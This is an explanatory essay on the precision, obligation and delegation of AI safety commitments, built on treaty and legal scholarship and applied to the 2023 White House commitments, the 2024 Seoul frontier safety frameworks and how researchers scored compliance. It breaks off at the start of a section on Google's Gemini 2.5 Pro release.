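# Precision and Flexibility in the Wording of AI Safety Commitments

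## How a commitment can be exact, binding or judged by others

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company or government about what it will or will not do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It might cover how a company tests a new model, who sees the results, or when the company will hold a model back. Leading developers made such commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some laws now hold companies to what they wrote. Some commitments are exact enough for a stranger to check, while others state a principle and leave the details for later. People who draft treaties, statutes and contracts have faced the same choice for much longer, and most of the terms for discussing it come from them.

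An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a company wants to promise that it will test its models for dangerous abilities. It could write the promise as a principle:

> We will thoroughly test our most powerful models for dangerous capabilities before we release them.

Or it could write a rule:

> Before we give anyone outside the company access to a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, two independent teams will each spend at least 30 days testing whether it can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. We will publish both reports in full on the day of release.

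(A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers by a computer, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total.)

A journalist checking the principle can find out little more than whether the company published anything about testing. She can't settle which models count as "most powerful", or whether a trial with fifty customers is a "release". If the company spent one afternoon on tests and thought that thorough, she could disagree, but she couldn't prove from the wording that she was right. With the rule, she can look for two reports on release day and ask the testers when they started. The training figure is harder to check, since only the company has the exact number and outsiders have to estimate it.

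The rule also has loopholes that the principle lacks. The company could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, run the model inside its own offices for a year without testing it, or allow the testers only ten questions a day for their 30 days. A model that was dangerous in some way other than biological or cyber would also pass. An honest reader would probably say the principle covers most of these cases. The principle therefore covers more conduct, but outsiders would find it harder to prove that the company had broken it.

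Neither version is legally binding, and neither names anyone other than the company to judge whether the company kept its commitment. Whether a commitment is binding and whether others judge it are separate questions from whether it is exact, and it helps to have a name for each.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The standard names for these qualities come from the study of treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

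**Obligation** is how strongly a commitment binds its author. It ranges from unconditional legal duties to texts whose authors expressly deny any intention to be bound, such as a 1992 statement of forest principles with "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. Many commitments fall in between. The International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, and other agreements have an escape clause, which allows departure under stated conditions. Putting "we aim to" in front of the invented testing rule would weaken its obligation without making its numbers any less exact.

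**Precision** is how far the wording narrows the reasonable readings of what the commitment requires. Abbott and colleagues give five indicators, from high to low:

1. determinate rules, which raise only narrow issues of interpretation;
2. wording that raises substantial but limited issues of interpretation;
3. wording that leaves broad areas of discretion;
4. "standards" that have meaning only in relation to a specific situation;
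5. wording so loose that nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

One of their examples of vague wording is the duty to "provide for high labor standards" in the labor agreement alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement. "Thoroughly test" belongs around the fourth or fifth step of their scale. They also expect a precise set of rules to be consistent, because two exact rules that contradict each other guide the reader no better than a single vague rule.

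**Delegation** is how far a third party, rather than the author, interprets and applies the commitment. It is highest when courts make binding decisions, lower with arbitration and mediation, and lowest when the parties bargain with each other. Delegation can also include writing further rules, as when an agency fills in the details of a general law.

Rating each dimension as high or low gives eight types of agreement.

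| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples from Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the UN's 1992 plan for sustainable development |
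| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank; UN specialized agencies |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act of 1975; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven; balance of power |

The rows run roughly from most to least law-like, with obligation counting most in the ordering, delegation next and precision least. Abbott and colleagues warn against reading the order strictly, especially in the middle rows, and do not claim that higher rows are better. Both versions of the invented promise fall near the bottom, the rule in type VII and the principle in type VIII. A company's safety framework, its published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, also falls near the bottom as long as the company alone writes it, interprets it and may change it.

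The dimensions can conflict. Bradley and Kelley (2008) point out in *The Concept of International Delegation* that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. The more the drafters settle in the text, the less they leave for a judge to decide.

### Vague wording and the question of who reads it

The exact version of a promise can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give an example, which they credit to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. If people normally drive at 50 miles per hour on a road and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal, a sign that reads "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a 55 limit changes nothing because everyone already complies. Exact wording can also include exceptions and loopholes that weaken a rule further.

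The example works because these drivers read "slowly" in good faith. Abbott and colleagues add that general wording usually lets people interpret a duty in their own favor, and how much this matters depends on whether somebody else has the final say. American antitrust law has long relied on a very loose phrase, a ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It works because courts apply the phrase case by case, and their decisions build up into a detailed body of law. Most of international politics has no such court. There, the parties that vague norms are meant to govern usually interpret those norms themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

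A voluntary promise by an AI company has no outside judge. The company decides what a word like "thoroughly" means, and it can tell critics that they have misunderstood. Exact wording partly makes up for the lack of a court because it lets outsiders say with some confidence that the company has broken its promise, although they still cannot make the company do anything about it.

Escape clauses allow exceptions to a binding duty, and some are much easier to abuse than others. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw once the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets governments restrict certain rights in an emergency, but its emergency clauses are quite precise and a court supervises their use.

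### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers call the two ways of writing the invented promise a rule and a standard. A rule is a directive whose content is fixed in advance, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour". With a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly", whoever applies the directive decides its content. Drafters often combine the two. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, banned price-fixing by name because its drafters could foresee it, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition to cover schemes they could not foresee.

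*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic account of the choice. A rule costs more to create, because whoever writes it must work out beforehand what people should do. A standard costs less to create but more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it requires, and a judge has to do so again afterwards. Which costs less overall depends largely on how often the situation comes up.

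Some made-up figures show how this works. Say it costs $1,000,000 in expert time to write a good testing rule and $100,000 to agree on a standard. Each time a company releases a model, somebody has to apply the text, at a cost of $5,000 under the rule and $65,000 under the standard. For *n* releases the totals are:

- rule: 1,000,000 + 5,000*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 65,000*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same at *n* = 15 releases. With five releases, the rule costs $1,025,000 and the standard $425,000, so writing the rule isn't worth the effort. With 40 releases, the rule costs $1,200,000 and the standard $2,700,000. Rules are the better choice when conduct is frequent and similar from one case to the next.

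This calculation holds only if the rule stays good. If the technology moves so fast that experts must write a new rule after every ten releases, they pay the million dollars four times over 40 releases. The total comes to $4,200,000, far more than the standard costs. This is a serious worry for AI because the conduct is becoming more frequent, which favors rules, but is also changing in kind, which weakens the case for them.

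Kaplow's second point is that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A speed limit is simple and a tax schedule can run to hundreds of pages, but both are rules. Rules can also cover both too much and too little. For example, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP catches some large harmless models and misses some small dangerous ones.

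In the example above, it does not matter who pays. But when a company writes its own promise, it would pay most of the $1,000,000 to write the rule, while journalists, researchers and regulators would bear much of the later cost of holding it to a standard. A company that considers only its own budget therefore has a reason to prefer the loose text, even when the exact text would cost less overall.

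### Does exact wording make people comply?

Treaty scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about whether people do what a treaty requires, and their dispute applies to AI commitments with few changes.

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties out of calculated self-interest. They attributed most apparent breaches to unclear language, a lack of capacity to carry out the promise, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Language is unclear partly because negotiators cannot foresee every case. Sometimes they foresee a problem but cannot agree on it, so they settle on wording that each side can read its own way. Both sides may then act in good faith and still accuse each other of cheating.

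Chayes and Chayes doubted that drafters should write everything down in detail. A list of forbidden acts lets people argue that anything not on it is allowed. As Chayes and Chayes put it, "precision generates loopholes", as in the US tax code. Someone then has to keep revising the text and ruling on what it means, and in time only a few experts can follow it. Chayes and Chayes thought a broad standard could serve the policy better than detailed regulations where there is some trust in the people who will apply it.

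The legal scholar Thomas Franck put more faith in exact rules, which Franck called "determinate". As Abbott and colleagues report the argument, precision makes a rule more legitimate in the eyes of those it addresses, and this legitimacy gives the rule a "compliance pull". On this view, clear wording changes how people behave even without enforcement, because an actor who breaks a clear rule has no respectable excuse.

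The hardest objection to both came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, and with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to write, and a high rate of compliance often reflects treaties that ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, so a shallow treaty can have perfect compliance and still have no effect.

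The testing promise can show this selection effect. Company A already tests each model for 35 days, promises 30, and never misses. Company B tests for 10 days, also promises 30, and manages 25. A compliance score would give A full marks and B zero, even though B now tests each model for 15 more days than before and A's promise has added no testing.

The selection effect also makes it hard to compare exact promises with vague ones. A company can safely promise to continue its existing routine, down to the day, while one that is unsure what it will manage has good reason to stay vague. If companies keep their exact promises more often, we can't tell from the compliance rate alone whether the wording is the cause, as Franck would expect, or whether companies are exact only about what they were already doing.

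### Four questions to put to any commitment

Compliance, in the narrow sense, means doing what the text of a commitment requires. Even this can be hard to measure. Chayes and Chayes ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Calling this a moderate record because Iraq respected three borders out of five would plainly be wrong. A company's score on its safety promises also depends on how the scorer divides and weights them. For the vaguest promises, it may be impossible to tell whether the company complied.

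*Did the commitment serve its purpose?* Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, as Chayes and Chayes note, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Gaming is a different failure, in which a party meets the letter of a commitment in a way that defeats its purpose. World trade rules bar governments from imposing import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, lawyers for the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The United States had imposed no official quota, but the producers could guess that refusing might have consequences.

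The boundary between ordinary caution and gaming is open to argument. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a line in the law exists so that people may deliberately come as close to it as they can without crossing. On that view, a company that stops training just short of 10²⁶ FLOP has done nothing wrong. Chayes and Chayes thought that deliberately testing a treaty's limits might ordinarily be inconsistent with good faith. For a safety promise, the answer depends on whether a model just under the line is about as dangerous as one just over it.

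A commitment becomes obsolete when its terms no longer match the risk because the technology or the world has changed, which can happen without bad faith. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) gives the example of a ban on horse-drawn carriages in a park. The ban would have been perfectly clear in 1885 but would have failed a year later, when the motor car arrived. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered the car without amendment. Canfil distinguishes two kinds of imprecise wording. A vague term, such as "thoroughly", has unclear boundaries, so opposing readings are equally plausible. A general term, such as "vehicle", covers a broad category but can have fairly sharp boundaries. A drafter who fears obsolescence can therefore, to some extent, choose broader categories without giving up clarity.

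*Would the author have done it anyway?* This question concerns the selection effect, and it is the hardest of the four to answer. The useful evidence is what the author did before the promise and what similar companies or states did without making one. Even that can mislead, because a promise may change conduct before anyone signs it. Chayes and Chayes describe how the American position on the 1985 ozone convention had to pass through the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and other offices. They argue that states partly discover their interests in negotiations of this kind. If so, the negotiations may have produced conduct that looks like an old habit by the day of signing, and a comparison that starts on that day won't capture that effect.

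## The White House commitments of 2023: eight broad promises scored

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made their first major set of joint promises to a government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round that September, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. Most of the promises were loosely worded, and a research team later tried to score each company against them.

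In outline, each company promised to:

1. red-team its models, which means having people try to make a model do harm, using both its own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and from its own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
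5. help people tell whether AI made an image or a recording, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mixes loose phrases with fairly exact ones. Under the seventh promise, companies "commit generally" to aims that include "advancing privacy, protecting children". It is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly break this promise, which puts it near the bottom of the precision scale of Abbott and colleagues. The third promise is much more concrete: companies agreed to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it"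 and to set up a program for detecting insider threats. They also agreed to store the weights in an "appropriately secure" environment, which leaves them some discretion.

The commitments leave a larger gap in what the companies would do about bad results. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming would affect decisions to release a model. A company could learn that its model helps people make biological weapons and release it anyway, and critics would struggle to show that it had broken any of the eight promises.

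### Which models the promises covered

In July the companies limited their model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that these promises therefore excluded any new system that was only as capable as GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could in principle release one model after another without the promises covering any of them.

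The word "current" made the scope even less clear. If it meant July 2023, the commitments covered most serious models released over the next two years. If it meant the day of a model's release, they covered only models more capable than any other at the time. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, was well ahead of Claude 2 but well behind OpenAI's o1, so it was covered on the first reading and exempt on the second.

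The White House changed the test for the September round. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* covered any model more powerful overall than the best one the signer had made so far. Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 on a scale of ability and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 70, the July wording exempts it and the September wording covers it. The two tests are the same for the company whose best model scores 100. Both exempt a cheaper model that is less powerful than its maker's best, however many people use it.

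The September text covered more models but also gave each company more say over what it had to do for them. Companies would now pay attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and red-team in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

Obligation and delegation were both low. The companies acted voluntarily and said only that they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. These ratings put the commitments in type VIII of Abbott and colleagues' scheme, along with the Group of Seven.

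### From a loose sentence to a score

No official judge existed, so Wang, Huang and two colleagues scored the companies themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each to all 16 companies, making 480 decisions. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

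The seventh promise shows how much the researchers had to add. They took four indicators from its main sentence: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. None of these specifies how much is enough, so the researchers wrote criteria and refined them as they scored. To earn the first point, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks. To earn the point on children, it had to do something such as working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse; funding outside research was not enough.

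Two companies earned the point for trust and safety teams, 12 for safety research, 10 for privacy and 11 for protecting children. The total was 35 of 64 possible points, or 55%.

Some of these decisions could easily have gone the other way. OpenAI lost the trust and safety point because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships, although Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined it.

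Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. If each had given the point at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%, so the criteria helped. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the remaining disagreement on ambiguous wording, along with differences in how much detail companies publish. This disagreement between readers is the study's most direct evidence about vagueness. It also fits Kaplow's account of standards, in which the people who apply a loose text have to work out the details its drafters left open.

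### Did the more concrete promises score higher?

Overall, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores for each promise are below, with the parts that the most and the fewest companies passed.

| Promise | Mean score | Part that most companies passed (of 16) | Part that fewest passed (of 16) |
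|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 92% | Marking images and video (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reports | 64% | Describing capabilities (16) | Publishing safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing non-public information with governments (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
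| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | Adding AI to an existing reward program (7) | Starting a new one (4) |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Keeping weights in a secure environment (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

Four of the promises name something definite that a company must build or publish: watermarks, public reports, rewards and weight security. Their scores average 53%, against 45% for the other four. This small advantage depends entirely on watermarks, for which the researchers gave full marks by default to the eight of 16 companies that had no flagship model producing images or sound. Without watermarks, the concrete promises average 41%, less than the other four. The grouping is also debatable, because the red-teaming promise comes with a definite list of dangers.

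The scoring method may even have favored loose wording, since a more detailed promise gives a scorer more ways to mark a company down. There were many ways to earn the point for advancing privacy, so ten companies earned it. To earn the point for the list of dangers in red-teaming, a company had to show that it had tested for every one. Google failed because its report covered weapons and social harms but not the risks of letting a model use tools. Microsoft failed because its testing framework left out models that copy themselves.

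The promise to reward outside reports scored too low for a different reason. The companies had promised either to start a new reward program or to add AI to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored each option separately, so a company that did exactly one, as Google and Meta did, got half marks for what looks like full compliance. If either option counts, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, and the score rises from 34% to 50%.

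Differences in compliance within a single promise probably come more from incentives than from wording. For example, one promise contains two duties that are about equally clear. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is also good advertising, but only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers.

### Why weight security came last

The promise to protect model weights is one of the most concrete of the eight, and it has the worst score. The paper gives two figures for that score, which differ in how they count Palantir. The researchers did not regard Palantir as a developer of leading models and passed it by default on all three indicators. Counting those passes gives 11 out of 48 (23%), and counting Palantir as zero gives 8 out of 48 (17%). The researchers also judged Scale AI on a software product, but they gave it no default passes and it scored zero.

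Secrecy is the most obvious explanation. A company that publishes details of its defenses helps people who want to get past them, and the companies had never promised to publish these details. Only the sixth promise, on public reports, required disclosure. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offer related security services to customers and may well protect their own models in the same way, but they scored zero because they had not said so. But secrecy doesn't explain why a company would say nothing at all. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats by indicating that it had a program to address them, which would be of little use to a thief.

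Cost may also matter, since strict access controls are expensive, slow researchers down and do little to attract customers. But the scores don't rise with company wealth. Google earned one of the three points and Meta none, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, earned two.

The promise had little relevance for some signers. Meta and Stability AI let anyone download some of their best models. They had promised to protect only unreleased weights, and a company has less reason to guard weights it plans to release soon. Palantir and Scale AI mainly build products for customers. But relevance can't fully explain the scores either, because Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and still missed two points out of three.

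All three explanations probably hold for some companies, and the study can't separate them. The concrete wording may have added to the problem, because the researchers required controls specific to model weights and gave no credit for good general security. Cohere, for example, got no credit for limiting access to its cloud systems to employees who needed it.

### Whether the promises changed anything

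A low score in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not disclose it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but lost the point for internal red-teaming because it had not shown which risks they covered. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä provided a partial check in 2024 by asking the first seven signers directly what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she, too, found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and outside reports. The agreement is reassuring, though in both cases the companies chose what to reveal.

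High scores may reflect the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described for treaties. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, while the other signers averaged 41%.

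Some of the evidence is older than the promises. Both of Meta's points for helping with society's greatest challenges come from documents dated 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children comes from a page dated 2019. Many of the companies that did well on watermarks follow a technical standard from a coalition that Adobe and Microsoft helped found in 2021. These companies did what they had promised, but their promises can't have caused them to do it.

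The researchers could not measure the effect of the promises because they had neither each company's score from before it signed nor the scores of similar companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral AI. The mean score of 53% is consistent with signing having had a large effect or none.

There was little sign of outright gaming, which companies hardly needed because the wording was so loose. All 16 earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared sensitive information there, and only seven companies earned the next point, for belonging to a forum where members do share it. Meta's own account counted public documents about its models as information sharing, while the researchers gave credit only for information that was not already public.

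### Three recommendations and a new accord

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations. Commitments should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They should fit the signer, so that companies without important models don't promise to guard them. And the public should be able to check them, for example through a report six months later on what each company did and whether it would have done so anyway.

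The first recommendation has less support than it seems to. The study shows that loose wording made the promises hard to judge, but not that exact wording would have made companies do more, because they all signed roughly the same text. The second has better support, given the odd results for Palantir and Scale AI. The White House had already moved that way in 2024, when its voluntary commitments on sexual images set different duties for Meta and Microsoft. The third would do the most to settle what the study could not, but Meta's reading of "information sharing" shows that a report alone would not be enough, and that somebody other than the company would have to decide what counts.

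President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Those commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and no one has the job of deciding when that has happened.

In September 2026, AI companies made a new set of promises to the White House, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which had all signed in 2023, joined it along with Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls",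 hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, like the 2023 promises, but it gives outsiders something to judge, even though each company hires its own auditor.

The wording was loose again at first, but some of it has since become more exact. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the government's AI task force and the companies set deadlines on 3 December 2026. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. However, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the parties have not yet fully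 defined the "critical areas" the new controls are meant to monitor. Anyone will be able to check whether a company hired its auditor on time, but what the auditor should look for will remain unclear until the parties settle that definition.

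## The Seoul commitments of 2024: a fixed deadline for documents of open content

Companies had already combined a firm date with open content in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included the large American developers and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more companies joined later.

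The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check online that day whether a company had published one.

The promises about the framework's contents are much looser. Companies would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but the wording does not specify who decides this. They would take advice on the thresholds from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and explain how they planned to stay below them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

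The strength of that last promise depends on the thresholds, which each company writes for itself, although the promise sounds absolute. One company might set its threshold at a model that helps a beginner make a known biological weapon, and another at a model that could kill a million people. If a model crossed the first threshold but not the second, the first company would have to stop to keep its promise, while the second could carry on and still keep its own.

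The drafters tried to limit this freedom by adding a note at the end of the text that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so the companies in effect promised to be exact later. They could change their approach as the science developed, but they had to explain why in public.

According to the law firm Freshfields, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union set out in Seoul to develop common thresholds themselves before the French summit, but the Paris summit produced none. The commitments also imposed little obligation, because the text describes them as voluntary and names no one to judge compliance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when a reporter asked the British government whether it would push for mandatory commitments, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

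There is a reasonable case for this design. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argued that governments can set broad goals, let companies find out what works, and then write the successful practices into law. For example, early airlines developed voluntary safety standards that regulators later built on. Wildeford also worried that AI moves too fast for a process that took aviation decades.

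### Who published a framework

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework by the time of the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published a first one by the Paris summit | Amazon, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft |
| Also published one | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published a draft for Paris and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Had published none by the latest counts | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

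Twelve of the 20 signatories published something, and eight did not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the eight, leaving out IBM and Samsung.

Some of the eight companies had little to put in a framework, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But the promise to publish a framework had no exception for such companies, so they clearly failed to keep it, even if the failure did little harm.

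xAI set itself a second deadline. Its draft in February 2025 came with a promise of a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. The final version appeared in August. Nobody had to interpret anything to see that xAI had missed its own date.

The timing suggests that the deadline led at least some companies to publish. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published documents around the Paris summit, and it is hard to see why five companies would have chosen the same few weeks without a deadline. All 12 companies that published were also signatories, while Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because companies that wanted to publish a framework had every reason to sign. Three of the 12 also don't count as evidence of the deadline's effect, because they already had frameworks.

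### What the scorers found

A company could meet the deadline with almost any document, so the documents have to be judged on their content. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to do this before most of them existed. Graders give a framework a grade from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help them. Two criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three cover whether the company is likely to follow it, and two cover whether outsiders can understand and check it.

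Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real companies. They suggested applying the rubric through surveys, expert panels or audits, and conceded that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and require considerable judgment.

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, used narrower questions. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to all 12 frameworks, which gave 780 scores. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

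| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores look very poor, partly because the benchmark is demanding. Nuclear engineers have had decades to work out what a good safety plan contains. It may be fairer to compare each framework with those of other AI companies. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12 would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

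Much of what the documents lacked was precision. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached, but most of the frameworks are not precise enough to allow this.

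Companies were more exact about security than about preventing misuse. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against theft, partly because it named its encryption standards, while no company scored more than 40% for safeguards on models in use. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow from established practice, where, in Kaplow's terms, others had already done the work of writing the rules.

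We can't tell from these scores whether exact wording improves conduct, because the researchers looked only at the frameworks and gave marks for exact wording. A company with strong private practices and a short document scores badly. A company can also promise more in its framework than it does in practice. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits. The companies that build the most capable models did not always have the best wording. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five got the top score, perhaps because it is easy to promise strict treatment of dangerous models that you aren't about to build.

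SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 came third.

### Wording that got looser

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Some of the changes replaced a number or a firm verb with softer wording.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google: when AI speeds up AI research enough to matter | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
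| Google: revising the safety argument for a model | The argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google: who reviews decisions | Three councils, by name | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: telling the police | xAI would notify them "immediately" | "we may notify" |

xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the draft's thresholds. The final framework came out a month later without them. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly set, and a draft binds nobody. But the sequence is awkward, and outsiders could notice it only because the draft was exact.

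Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for these changes, although they accept that looser public wording need not mean looser practice. If they are right, the companies fell short of one of the clearer duties in the Seoul text, the duty to explain changes and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which published long explanations when it loosened its own policy in 2026.

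### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company had broken the Seoul commitments depended on the meaning of one ordinary word. On 25 March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called the release "experimental". It published a six-page model card about three weeks later and a longer technical report at the end of April.

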